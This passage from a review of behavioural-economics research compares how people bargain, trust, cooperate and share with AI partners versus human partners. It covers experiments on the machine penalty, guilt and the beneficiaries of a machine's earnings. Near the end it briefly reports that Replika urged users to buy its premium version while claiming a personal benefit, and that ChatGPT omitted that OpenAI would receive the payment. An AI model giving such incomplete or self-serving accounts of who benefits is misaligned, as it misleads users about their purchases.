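The number of rounds may help explain why the two experiments differ. Over 21 rounds, participants may have hoped to teach the AI to make better offers, which is impossible in a single round. Treiman and colleagues found that people accepted fewer unfair offers when they knew their choices would train an AI. The single-round experiment also had tiny stakes, but low stakes should make rejection easier, so they do not explain why people accepted more from an AI.

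Other studies found little difference between AI and human proposers. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in which ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of some participants, who received whatever it earned. Responders demanded an average minimum of 4.17 from ChatGPT and 4.12 from a person, a statistically significant difference of about 1 per cent. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) found that participants generally did not distinguish between human and algorithmic opponents. It also made no difference whether the algorithm imitated people, tried to earn as much as possible or came without an explanation. This is hard to reconcile with an intention-based theory, because an algorithm designed to maximise its earnings is the closest a program comes to being intentionally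 greedy.

These results do not show that people generally punish an AI more or less than a person. *AI-induced indifference*, which reports four experiments with 2,425 people, found that participants who had been treated unfairly by an AI were less likely to pay to punish an unfair person afterwards. It also found that people blame an AI less than a person for an unfair allocation. If blame were the only reason people reject offers, they would consistently reject fewer offers from an AI. They do not, which suggests that blame is only part of the reason.

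Responders may also prefer to avoid AI proposers. Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) let responders choose between bargaining with a person, a person advised by an AI, or an autonomous AI. Many preferred a person even when this cost them money. An experiment that assigns partners at random cannot detect this reluctance, because its participants cannot choose their partners.

### Bargaining over several stages

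Outside the laboratory, a buyer who rejects a price can usually suggest another. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) studied this kind of bargaining with an alternating-offer game. Two players divide 100 points, worth 40 yen each. The first player makes an offer, and if the second rejects it, the second makes a counteroffer. If the first player rejects the counteroffer, he makes a final offer, and if the second player rejects that too, both get nothing. With each new stage, the first player's points lose 40 per cent of their value and the second player's lose 60 per cent.

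Two selfish players can work out the result by reasoning backwards from the third stage. There the first player would keep all 100 points, which would by then be worth 36 to him. In the second stage, the second player must therefore offer him 60 points, which would also be worth 36 to him. This leaves the second player 40 points, worth 16 by then. The first player can therefore open with an offer of 16, which the second has no reason to refuse.

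Fu and colleagues assigned 78 people, mostly students at the University of Osaka, to three groups of 26. People in one group played with each other, and those in the other two played with GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI. Almost nobody offered as little as 16. The model nearly always opened with 40, and people offered each other an average of 41.7. When responders were offered less than half, they accepted 85.3 per cent of offers from people and 86.0 per cent of those from the model. Offers from people varied more in size, but acceptance rates still did not differ significantly after the researchers controlled for this. The study is weaker evidence about how people respond to very unfair offers, because they rarely refuse 40 per cent from anyone.

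The few people who rejected the model's opening offer could not have gained points by doing so. A responder who refuses 40 points gets at most 40 points' worth in the next stage, even if he demands everything and the model agrees. All 18 responses that rejected the opening offer asked for less, in real value, than the responder had just turned down. On average, these responders proposed to keep about 81 points and give the model 19. After the loss from delay, that would be worth about 32 to the responder and 12 to the model, instead of 40 and 60. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, somebody who does not mind being ahead would make this trade if *a* were greater than about 0.4. The responders may have disliked being behind the model that much, or they may have underestimated how much they would lose from the delay.

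People who made the opening offer did treat the two kinds of partner differently, offering the model 38.2 points on average and a person 41.7. Dvorak and colleagues also found that proposers offered less when ChatGPT would decide whether to accept. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), players labelled as AI received lower opening offers in a three-player bargaining game. But proposers may expect a machine to be more willing than a person to accept a low offer, so making one need not reflect indifference to fairness.

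In the third group of Fu and colleagues' experiment, each participant had a 50 per cent chance of being paid what the model had earned against somebody else, instead of his own earnings. Points given to the model could therefore benefit another person, though participants had to infer this from the rule. They accepted 97.6 per cent of the model's unfair offers, significantly more than when its earnings went to nobody. Ozkes and colleagues likewise found people more willing to give up money when an algorithm's earnings benefited a person.

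This counts against the version of inequity aversion in which only people's winnings matter. That version predicts more rejections when a person receives the model's share, because otherwise the responder has nobody to envy. Responders instead seem to have been reluctant to take money from someone who had not made the offer. An intention-based theory explains this reluctance well, but it does not explain why anybody rejected the model's offers when no person would receive its share.

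### Which rules do people apply to a machine's offer?

These rejection rates do not show whether people think a fairness norm applies to a program's offer. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked about the norm directly. They had participants rate how socially appropriate various choices were, and paid a bonus to those whose rating matched the most common answer in their group. The bonus encourages participants to report what they think others approve of, which is close to Bicchieri's normative expectation, and gives them no reason to make their own opinions look better.

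In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the UK rated how appropriate each whole-pound split of £10 was in a dictator game. Half judged splits made by a person, and half judged splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Both groups rated the equal split as most appropriate. The norm of splitting equally therefore still applied when the model decided, at least when it was acting for someone.

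But participants judged the model more strictly. They rated every split that gave the recipient £7 or less as less appropriate when the model made it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gap was largest when the recipient got £4 (0.21) and nearly as large for the equal split (0.20), which is unfair to no one. Participants may therefore have partly disapproved of letting a model divide the money at all. But the gap was larger on average for splits that favoured the dictator than for those that favoured the recipient, so participants also seem to have objected more to selfishness when it came from a model.

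The second experiment asked 1,505 people in the US how appropriate it was to reject various offers in the ultimatum game. They considered rejecting a low offer about equally appropriate whether a person or a language model had made it. This matches the small differences in actual rejections that Dvorak, Ozkes and Fu and their colleagues found. People in the first experiment disapproved more of a model's low splits than a person's, so the result also shows that disapproving of an offer is different from thinking somebody should punish it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that responders do not want to punish the person who delegated the decision.

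Surprisingly, participants found it more appropriate to reject a generous offer from an AI model than from a person. If the AI model offers £8 out of £10, the person it represents is left with £2, and Niszczota and Antoniou think that people regard this as unfair to that person. Fehr and Schmidt's model does not easily explain rejecting such an offer, because rejection costs the responder £8 and leaves the other person with nothing. Borthakur and colleagues found the reverse in actual play, where people rejected fewer advantageous offers from an AI than from a person. It is easier to approve of turning down £8 than to turn it down, and Niszczota and Antoniou's participants rated a single hypothetical decision, while Borthakur and colleagues' participants played repeatedly and made real choices.

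Niszczota and Antoniou also reversed the roles, so that a language model responded to a person's offer on somebody else's behalf. Overall, participants rated the model's rejections no differently from a human responder's, although the researchers had expected them to object that a tool shouldn't punish anyone. Participants were wary of letting a model decide how to share money, but accepted that it could refuse an unfair share for the person it represented.

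## Do people exploit a machine that they expect to cooperate?

Karpus and colleagues studied whether people take advantage of a machine that cooperates, whereas in the ultimatum game people respond to a machine that may treat them unfairly. They ran nine experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Several earlier experiments had found a machine penalty, meaning that people cooperated less when they believed their partner was a machine rather than a human, but the reason was still unclear.

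One possible reason people cooperate less with machines than with other people is distrust. Cooperating is risky if the other side may act selfishly, and people may expect a machine to do so. People are often reluctant to rely on a forecasting algorithm even after seeing it predict better than they do, which gives this idea some support. The other possible reason is algorithm exploitation, in which people expect a machine to cooperate and take advantage of this more than they would with a person. For example, a driver might refuse to let a driverless car in out of distrust, because he doubts that it would ever do the same for him, or to exploit it, because he is confident that it will wait.

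Both drivers do the same thing, so Karpus and colleagues asked participants in the first eight experiments to predict their partner's choice and rate how sure they were. They did not pay for correct predictions, because a player could then insure himself by cooperating while betting that his partner would defect. Participants may be careless with unpaid predictions, but probably no more so with one kind of partner than with the other.

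### Trusting an AI and cheating it

In the first experiment, 403 people played the two-choice trust game, in which a first player who trusts gives up a guaranteed 30 points and gets 70 if the partner chooses the equal split, or nothing otherwise. First players trusted an AI about as readily as a person, with 78 per cent letting an AI decide and 74 per cent letting a person decide. Slightly more than half of each group expected an equal split. More people trusted than expected an equal split, which made sense because trusting earns more points on average whenever the chance of an equal split is above three in seven, or about 43 per cent.

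Among second players, however, 75 per cent chose the equal split when a person had trusted them, but only 34 per cent did when an AI had. The equal split gave them 70 points instead of 100, a loss of 60 cents. Before they learned what their partner had done, 79 per cent had expected a person to trust them and 83 per cent had expected an AI to. Distrust cannot explain why they treated the AI worse, because second players know that their partner has already cooperated and can no longer harm them.

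An AI that trusted these participants would have received 70 points about a third of the time, for an average of roughly 24 points. It could have had 30 by ending the game. A person who trusted another person averaged about 53. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines that learn from dealing with people may come to predict less cooperation and cooperate less themselves. In this game, a program that learned only to maximise its points would stop trusting people and end the game instead.

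### What the other games rule out

The second player in the trust game is certain to gain by cheating. To see whether people also exploit an AI when they can't be sure what it will do, Karpus and colleagues used two games in which both players choose at the same time. In one experiment, 201 people played the prisoner's dilemma, and in another, 204 people played Chicken. Chicken has the same payoffs as the prisoner's dilemma, except that a player who cooperates while the other defects gets 20 points instead of nothing, and two defectors get nothing instead of 30 each.

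This difference is a good test of distrust. Someone who expects his partner to defect should defect in the prisoner's dilemma, to get 30 points instead of nothing, but cooperate in Chicken, to get 20 instead of nothing. So if people distrusted an AI, they should cooperate with it less in the prisoner's dilemma and more in Chicken.

Defecting against a cooperator in these games also leaves the defector with more points than their partner, so people might exploit an AI because they want to beat it. Karpus and colleagues tested this by having 205 people play a game called Stag Hunt. Two cooperators get 100 points each, a defector gets 50 whatever their partner does, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. Someone who expects their partner to cooperate therefore earns most by cooperating too. They would defect only if beating their partner mattered more to them than earning another 50 points.

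The table gives the results of the three games, with the figure for a human partner first and the figure for an AI second.

| | Expected the partner to cooperate | Cooperated | Cooperated, among those who expected it of the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 59% / 52% | 49% / 36% | 71% / 54% |
| **Chicken** | 67% / 70% | 69% / 56% | 73% / 57% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 78% / 79% | 86% / 80% | 98% / 91% |

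Participants' expectations of cooperation did not differ significantly between AI and human partners in any of the games. Yet they cooperated less with an AI in both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, which is strong evidence against distrust as the explanation. In these two games, they were also about as confident in predicting cooperation from an AI as from a person, so hidden doubts about the AI do not explain the lower cooperation.

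The evidence from these two games is weaker than that from the trust game. Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, both gaps would narrowly miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. Two similar gaps in separate experiments are harder to attribute to chance than one, but each is only 13 percentage points, compared with 41 in the trust game.

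Most people who expected an AI to cooperate in these two games also cooperated with it, but only a third of second players in the trust game did so once they knew that the AI had trusted them. With human partners, the rate was between 71 and 75 per cent in all three cases. Knowing for certain that a partner has cooperated seems to make people more willing to exploit an AI, but not a person. Perhaps people who choose at the same time as an AI assume that it will choose as they do, since Karpus and colleagues had told them it was being developed to respond to outcomes as people do. This assumption doesn't matter to a second player, because the AI has already chosen.

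In Stag Hunt, the overall difference was not significant. Among those who expected cooperation, 2 of 82 defected against a person and 7 of 79 against an AI. Karpus and colleagues attribute this small gap to participants being less sure about the AI. The game can detect only a strong desire to win, because a player who defects gives up 50 points to get 50 points ahead. A milder desire to beat the machine could still influence people in games where winning also earns them more points. But the results can be explained without any such desire, because people who attach no value to a machine's points would behave in the same way.

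This need not contradict the Sharing Game, in which students gave up points to stop a computer getting more than they did. Two players who cooperate in Stag Hunt get equal scores, so the machine has no lead for people to resent. People may dislike being behind a machine but still be unwilling to give up points to get ahead of it.

### Is an AI just another outsider?

The machine penalty differs from the bias people show against other groups, such as other nationalities. People also cooperate less with outsiders than with members of their own group, but a 2014 meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, which Karpus and colleagues cite, found that they do so because they expect less cooperation from outsiders. Participants in the experiments by Karpus and colleagues cheated an AI even though they expected it to cooperate as much as a person would.

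This rules out ordinary distrust of outsiders, but people may still see machines as outsiders to whom they owe less. In *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch also found that people gave more money to a human than to a computer, and they examined the difference in terms of how people sort others into groups. Karpus and colleagues note that workers on Mechanical Turk tend to favour one another, and the instructions described the human partner as another participant who was "also online like you". Some of the 75 per cent who cooperated with a person may have done so out of loyalty to a fellow worker, and the gap might be smaller if the human partner came from outside Mechanical Turk.

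Karpus and colleagues also tested whether people act on intuition with a human partner but think harder with an AI, and found no support for this. Such a difference would fit Nass and Moon's account, in which people respond socially out of habit unless something makes them stop and think. If people were reasoning their way out of a habit of fairness, their choices with an AI should have shown more signs of deliberation. The participants who cheated the AI may therefore have had no such habit to overcome, at least with machines.

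### AI agents that earn money for an institution

Participants in the first four experiments may have cheated the AI because it seemed to harm nobody. The description of how the AI was being developed may also have influenced them. Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game with 422 new participants and Chicken with 214, all paired with an AI. They told half the participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented, and told the other half nothing about how the AI reasoned.

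In the trust game, people again expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person and remained keen to exploit it under both descriptions. An institution's gain therefore did not protect the AI from exploitation, although participants may not have cared much about an institution they knew nothing about. In Chicken, more people cooperated with the AI than in the original experiment. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to somewhat less exploitation and partly to greater risk aversion, since they collected these data in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cooperating is the cautious choice because it guarantees at least 20 points, while defecting may earn nothing.

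The replications had no new human pairs, so the only human figures to compare against were from 2019, before the pandemic. If people had become more cooperative with everyone since then, this comparison would understate the machine penalty. The new trust game results therefore support the original finding fairly well, but the Chicken results are hard to interpret.

### Exploiting an act of kindness

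In the trust game, even a selfish first player may choose to trust, so the second player might feel that he owes nothing to a partner who was only looking after himself. If participants assumed selfish motives more often about an AI than about a human, they could have cheated the AI without ignoring any kindness.

Karpus and colleagues designed a game called Reciprocity to remove this excuse. The first player can end the game or pass the decision to the second player, who can end the game or hand the decision back. Handing it back could earn the second player less than ending the game would, and can't earn more, so the second player has no selfish reason to do it. The first player then either splits four stars evenly or keeps them all. Each star was worth 50 cents, so repaying the second player's kindness cost the first player a dollar.

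The AI always played second in this experiment, which had 326 participants. Among first players, 91 per cent passed the decision to an AI and 86 per cent passed it to a person. Passing the decision makes sense only if the first player expects the partner to hand it back, so people appear to have expected both to cooperate. But when the partner handed it back, 43 per cent reciprocated if the partner was a person and only 22 per cent if it was an AI. These figures come from 49 and 51 people respectively, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap is also significant on a two-sided test. Karpus and colleagues registered their plan for this experiment before collecting the data, which reduces the risk that they chose a favourable analysis afterwards.

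Surprisingly, even human partners received less in Reciprocity than in the trust game, although they had been kinder. Under Fehr and Schmidt's model, this may be because the temptation was greater. In that model, *b* measures how strongly someone dislikes being ahead. Cheating in the trust game is worth 100 − 100*b*, so a second player prefers 70 points each if *b* is greater than 0.3. Taking everything in Reciprocity is worth 4 − 4*b*, so a first player prefers two stars each only if *b* is greater than 0.5. Fewer people should therefore cooperate in Reciprocity, and fewer did, whether their partner was a person or an AI. The model can also describe algorithm exploitation as a lower *b* for machines than for people.

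Karpus and colleagues doubt that a dislike of inequality fully explains people's choices, because people also seem to cooperate to match a sacrifice the other side has made. If so, people may repay an AI less because they do not think it sacrifices anything.

### Guilt

After each game, participants rated their guilt and five other emotions about the outcome on a scale from 0 to 6. The starkest difference was among first players who had taken everything in Reciprocity. Those who had exploited an AI felt significantly less guilty than those who had exploited a person.

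This comparison may understate the difference in guilt. In that game, 78 per cent of first players took everything from a kind AI, while 57 per cent took everything from a kind person. The group that exploited the AI therefore probably included some people whose conscience would have stopped them from exploiting a person, yet it reported less guilt. But participants described their feelings only after choosing. Some may have reported guilt about exploiting a person because they thought they ought to feel it, without thinking the same about an AI.

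Earlier experiments had a similar result. In *People Do Not Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) had people play several bargaining games and told them that they were facing either a person or a computer. People felt less guilt about making unfair offers to the computer. Someone making an opening offer is not betraying a partner who has been kind to them, so people seem to feel less guilt about being unfair to a machine whether or not it has done anything for them.

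*People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines* (de Melo and Gratch, 2015) suggests that dealing with a machine does not weaken every emotion equally. Fehr and Schmidt's model can represent both feelings. Its *a*, which measures how much someone dislikes being behind, resembles envy, and its *b* resembles guilt. If people keep most of *a* with machines but lose most of *b*, they will reject a machine's low offer and also take everything from a machine that trusts them. This would explain why a machine penalty of 41 points can appear in the trust game even though several ultimatum game experiments found that people rejected unfair offers from machines and humans at similar rates.

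Not all the evidence supports this idea. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reports that when nobody received the machine's earnings, participants on average hardly minded earning more or less than the machine. Few gave up money either to benefit the machine or to reduce its earnings. People may therefore envy machines less consistently than the title of the 2015 paper implies.

It is also unclear whether people exploit machines because they feel little guilt, or feel little guilt because they think they have done nothing wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, a paper on how shoppers treat human staff and machines, proposes that people see their dealings with AI as an exchange in which neither side owes the other kindness. If so, failing to be kind breaks no rule, and people have nothing to feel guilty about. In Bicchieri's terms, they would be treating the machine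 as outside the norm. Measuring guilt afterwards cannot show whether guilt restrains people. To test that, an experimenter would have to change how guilty people expect to feel and see whether their choices change.

In a later study, Karpus and colleagues found that people in Japan who had exploited a cooperative AI felt more guilt than people in the United States who had done the same. They rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 in the United States.

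### How general is the pattern?

March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 experiments in which people played economic games with computers. He left out experiments that deceived participants, so participants' disbelief should be less of a problem than in much of the other research. He found that people generally behaved more selfishly and rationally with computers than with other people, and often learned to exploit the computers.

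But much of the exploitation in his review was not unfair. Many of the experiments used games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and people learned to spot and beat a program that played badly. A player can't be generous in such a game without losing, so nobody expects generosity. But sophisticated trading programs earned more than human traders in some simulated markets, and people failed to beat a simple program that imitated successful players.

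In experiments from before the 1970s with repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where both players can gain from cooperating, people cooperated more when the computer cooperated more. They cooperated most with programs that responded to their choices, for instance by copying their last move. Exploiting such a program in one round brings a penalty in the next, which is not possible in the one-shot games that Karpus and colleagues used. In the published version of his review, *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence* (2021), March concludes that people can cooperate with computers as much as with one another, depending on what they know about the computers.

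Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, combined the results of 146 studies that compared how people respond to human and artificial partners. The artificial partners included robots, chatbots and virtual characters. Zhou and colleagues included a study only if both kinds of partner did the same task equally well, which makes it less likely that people were responding to a difference in skill. They sorted the results into 23 kinds of response and analysed each separately. Four of these bear on exploitation:

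| Response | Average difference (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prosocial behaviour** | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 | 9 |
| **Moral engagement** | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 | 8 |
| **Strategic economic behaviour** | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 | 13 |
| **Behavioural trust** | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 | 18 |

Researchers can use the measure *g* to compare studies that used different scales. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals vary), with a correction for small samples. A negative *g* here means that people showed less of the response with a machine than with a human. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of −0.65 means that about 74 per cent of people with a human partner behave more prosocially than the average person with a machine, compared with 50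 per cent if the partner made no difference.

Prosocial behaviour means voluntarily helping somebody, for example by sharing money in a dictator game. Moral engagement covers moral acts, moral intentions and feelings of guilt. People showed less of both with machines than with humans, and the results were fairly consistent across studies. Behavioural trust means making oneself vulnerable to a partner, as the first player does in the trust game. On average, people showed almost the same behavioural trust towards machines as towards humans. This combination is what algorithm exploitation predicts, and it comes from many tasks and research groups. However, results for behavioural trust varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so people may well distrust machines in some situations.

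### Why is the difference in strategic behaviour so small?

The figure for strategic economic behaviour is harder to reconcile with Karpus and colleagues' findings. This category covers deliberate choices in economic games where each player's earnings depend on what the other does, and all five games that Karpus and colleagues used fit that description. Yet the average difference is −0.09, and Zhou and colleagues' analysis favours no difference by about four to one.

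The most likely reason is that an average over such games combines choices that test fairness with choices that do not. In the experiments of Karpus and colleagues, the usual conversion from percentages to this scale gives a difference of −0.99 for second players in the trust game and −0.55 for the last choice in Reciprocity. The difference is about −0.3 for both the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, −0.22 for Stag Hunt, and 0.10 in the machine's favour for first players in the trust game. The differences are largest where a player can gain by cheating a partner he knows has cooperated, and small where a selfish player would do well to cooperate anyway. A collection with many games where selfish players would cooperate would show little difference on average, even if people readily exploited machines whenever they could gain by it.

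Zhou and colleagues' categories may add to this effect. They counted sharing in dictator games, where generosity is the only reason to give, as prosocial rather than strategic behaviour. The strategic category includes offers in ultimatum games and cooperation in repeated games, which can come from fairness or self-interest, and people remain self-interested with machines. People may also become more calculating with machines without becoming less cooperative. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) used economic theory to predict when people would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that could go on indefinitely. The predictions were more accurate when people faced an AI that maximised its profits.

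A small average difference in strategic behaviour is therefore compatible with algorithm exploitation, but it is evidence against the broader claim that people cooperate less with machines in economic games generally.

The larger differences in the table also need some caution because they come from only nine and eight of the 146 studies. Researchers are more likely to publish a striking difference than a null result. Zhou and colleagues tested for this bias only in categories with at least ten studies, so they did not test the two that matter most here. The results are reassuringly consistent, but they could also look that way if studies that found nothing remain unpublished.

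The meta-analysis also covers only an earlier generation of machines, because Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found no study of generative AI that met their criteria. They suggest that long, personal conversations with language models may make people see machines as more likeable or competent, but may not make people more generous to them. More recent research casts doubt on the finding about trust. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew that an AI was making decisions for their partner.

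### The people who kept faith

About a third of second players in the trust game, 26 out of 77, split the points equally with an AI that had trusted them. Each gave up 60 cents to do so, with nothing to gain and no prospect of meeting the AI again. The share would have been close to zero if everyone had acted on the mindless-machine view, and about three quarters if people had treated machines exactly as they treat one another, as the strongest version of CASA implies.

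Economists have often attributed such generosity to confusion. In public goods games that March reviews, people contributed about half as much when the other players were computers with fixed contributions as when they were human. Researchers concluded that roughly half of what people normally contribute comes from misunderstanding the game. But this conclusion assumes that nobody who understood the game would be generous to a computer, which is the point in dispute. Better evidence comes from studies where simpler games and instructions reduced the apparent effect of confusion, which suggests that some people do give to computers by mistake.

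Misunderstanding is a less convincing explanation in the trust game, because the second player has only two options and participants had to calculate the points and earnings for two possible outcomes correctly before they could play. They may still have been confused in another way, understanding the payoffs but behaving as they would with a person, much as Nass and Moon's theory of mindless responses predicts. *Sharing money with humans versus computers* found that participants who gave money to a computer reported acting as if they were playing with humans.

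In the first four experiments of Karpus and colleagues, people who cooperated with an AI were more likely to give selfish reasons than people who cooperated with a person. This makes cooperation with an AI weaker evidence of fairness in most of the games, but a second player who splits the points equally has no selfish reason to do so. Such a player may think a favour should be returned whether a person or a machine did it. He may also prefer the equal split because it produces 140 points in total, while cheating produces only 100, although the extra points matter only if somebody benefits from them. March points out that the experimenter keeps a computer's earnings when they go to no other player, so somebody who is generous to a computer may be thinking of a person.

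## Does it matter whether a person stands behind the machine?

Most experiments with machine partners do not tell participants what happens to the money the machine earns. Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis, in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (2023), reviewed the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 left this out. In 14 studies participants read that the machine kept its earnings, and in five that nobody received them. Only nine had a human beneficiary, a person who receives the machine's earnings. This was the programmer in two studies and somebody who had no part in the game in the other seven.

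This is a serious flaw, because people who share less with a machine than with a person may care less about machines, or they may assume that nobody loses. Outside the laboratory, somebody usually does lose. For example, the empty car at the side road may be on its way to collect a passenger, who will wait longer if no driver lets it in.

Few people think that a machine wants money for itself. Von Schenk and colleagues cite a survey in which 299 people rated statements from 0 (definitely disagree) to 100 (definitely agree). The average rating was 26 for the statement that machines need or desire money and 83 for the same statement about humans. The statement that machines behave as if they desire money because someone has programmed them that way averaged 65.

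### Six partners

Von Schenk and colleagues tested whether it matters where the money goes in an online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions. Each decision-maker had one kind of partner and chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one of which paid the decision-maker more. Some played a dictator game with a passive partner. Others played a game in which the partner moved first and could either settle for a fixed division or let the participant choose. These participants decided before they knew the partner's move, so a machine could not influence them by playing differently from a person. One of the 30 rounds counted for payment.

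The table shows how often participants took the option that paid them less, which von Schenk and colleagues count as sharing.

| Partner | Who received the partner's money | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| **Person** | That person | 30% |
| **Machine** | An uninvolved participant | 24% |
| **Machine** | The programmer | 24% |
| **Machine** | No information | 14% |
| **Machine** | The machine itself | 13% |
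| **Machine** | Nobody | 9% |

People shared less with machines than with other people, but most of that gap disappeared when a person received the machine's earnings. They shared about 6 percentage points less with a machine that earned money for somebody than with a person, and 17 to 21 points less with a machine that earned it for itself or for nobody. Participants who weren't told who received the money behaved like those whose machine kept it. Most earlier experiments have therefore probably measured how people treat a machine that earns nothing for anyone.

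It made no significant difference whether the money went to the programmer, who had done some work, or to a participant who had done none. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people may think less about who deserves money when they interact through a machine. But participants may also have favoured the other participant as a fellow online worker, which would have offset the programmer's stronger claim.

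Participants gave some money even to a machine that earned money for nobody, apparently mainly because sharing sometimes increased the two players' total. When sharing did not increase the total, only 3 to 5 per cent gave money to such a machine, and von Schenk and colleagues attribute these gifts to confusion or a wish to look good to the experimenters.

### How much is the machine's pound worth?

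These percentages depend on the particular choices that participants faced. To get a more general measure, von Schenk and colleagues estimated how much weight people put on a partner's money. Let *m* be the participant's own payoff and *p* the partner's. Leaving reciprocity aside, a division is worth

(1 − *w*)*m* + *wp*

to the participant, where *w* is the weight on the partner's payoff. A purely selfish person has a *w* of zero, and someone who cares equally about both payoffs has a *w* of 0.5. The model allows *w* to take one value when the participant is ahead of the partner and another when he is behind.

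When participants were ahead of a human partner, they put an average weight of 0.35 on the partner's payoff and 0.65 on their own. Someone with these weights would give up at most 0.35/0.65 of a pound to raise the partner's payoff by £1, an amount von Schenk and colleagues put at £0.53. When the partner was a machine with a human beneficiary, the weight on its payoff was 0.24 or 0.25, and the same calculation gives about £0.31. When the machine had no beneficiary, or participants had no information about one, the weight was between −0.01 and 0.05, so they would give up at most about five pence.

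When participants were behind, the weight was close to zero with every partner, at −0.07 with a person and between −0.12 and 0.04 with the machines. A negative weight means that participants would pay to reduce their partner's payoff. At −0.07, they would pay about six pence to take £1 from a person.

These weights match the coefficients in Fehr and Schmidt's model, except that one has the opposite sign. For a player who is ahead, *x* − *b*(*x* − *y*) equals (1 − *b*)*x* + *by*, so the weight is *b*. For a player who is behind, *x* − *a*(*y* − *x*) equals (1 + *a*)*x* − *ay*, so the weight is −*a*. A weight of −0.07 therefore corresponds to an *a* of 0.07, far below the 1/3 above which a responder in the ultimatum game would reject $2 out of $10. Many people do reject such offers, so they probably object to what the proposer did as well as to being behind.

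In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, a second player prefers the equal split only if the weight *b* is greater than 0.3. The average *b* is just above 0.3 with a person and far below it with a machine that has no human beneficiary, which fits the large gap they found. With a machine that has a beneficiary, the average is slightly below 0.3, so we would expect people to share with it more often than with one that earns for nobody. Karpus and colleagues saw no such increase when their AI earned money for an unnamed institution.

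Von Schenk and colleagues also report that people stop returning favours when no person benefits. But their evidence that participants returned favours even to people is weak. A kind first move by a person raised the weight participants put on their partner's payoff by 0.13, and an unkind one raised it by 0.10. Every first move was either kind or unkind, so kindness made a difference of only 0.03. Both effects were about zero or slightly negative when the partner was a machine with no human beneficiary. Participants therefore seem to have lost mostly a general concern for their partner, and only partly gratitude.

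An average weight near zero can also hide large differences between people, because some may be generous to a machine while others want to beat it. Von Schenk and colleagues therefore used a statistical method to sort participants into types by their choices. With a human partner, 73 per cent were classed as people who dislike being ahead and return kindness. The share was 52 or 58 per cent when a human received the machine's earnings. Participants of another type, labelled spiteful, prefer to be ahead. They made up 11 per cent with a human partner, 41 per cent when the machine kept its earnings and 55 per cent when nobody received them.

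"Spiteful" is a harsh word for someone who wants to earn more than a machine whose money goes to nobody, since no one is worse off. Few participants gave up money to reduce such a machine's payoff, so many of those labelled spiteful may have been happy to beat the machine but unwilling to pay to do it.

### What people assume when nobody tells them

After the games, von Schenk and colleagues asked participants what they thought had happened to the machine's money. Among those who had received no information, 42 per cent wrote that nobody got it and 4 per cent that the experimenter kept it. The researchers then gave the same instructions to 150 other people, who did not play. Only 18 per cent of them thought nobody got the money, and 21 per cent thought the experimenter kept it.

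Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that the players' beliefs were self-serving. Someone who has kept money from a machine has a reason to think that no one lost by it, while someone who has only read the instructions does not. This is plausible, but the players described their beliefs after making their choices. They may have acted selfishly because they thought nobody would lose, or acted selfishly first and found the excuse later.

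The two groups may also have disagreed less than it seems. An experimenter who does not pay out money still has it, so "nobody gets it" and "the experimenter keeps it" describe almost the same event. The two answers together make up 46 per cent of the players' replies and 40 per cent of the readers'. The players may therefore have differed from the readers mainly in preferring the description in which nobody loses. That preference is also self-serving, but it is not a factual error.

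Companies can leave their customers similarly uncertain. Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy their premium versions. Replika, which its makers advertise as a companion, encouraged them to buy and indicated that it would benefit personally. ChatGPT gave no clear recommendation. It said it would not benefit personally from the payment, but did not mention that OpenAI would receive the money.

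### When a machine decides for a person

Dvorak and colleagues studied what happens when players can't easily overlook the person who benefits from the machine's decisions. They recruited 2,905 people in the United Kingdom to play five games. In each game, participants played first as someone for whom ChatGPT might decide, then as the partner of such a person. Having been in the first role, they knew that a real participant would receive whatever ChatGPT earned. In most versions of the experiment, the partner made two choices, one in case the other person decided and one in case ChatGPT did. In the trust game, a second player who cared only about how much money each person ended up with would have had little reason to treat the two cases differently once the first player had sent money.

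| | The person decides | ChatGPT decides for the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusted the other side** | 74% | 62% |
| **Returned after receiving 6 points** | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| **Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma** | 56% | 49% |
| **Cooperated in Stag Hunt** | 76% | 70% |
| **Offered out of 10 in the ultimatum game** | 4.81 | 4.53 |

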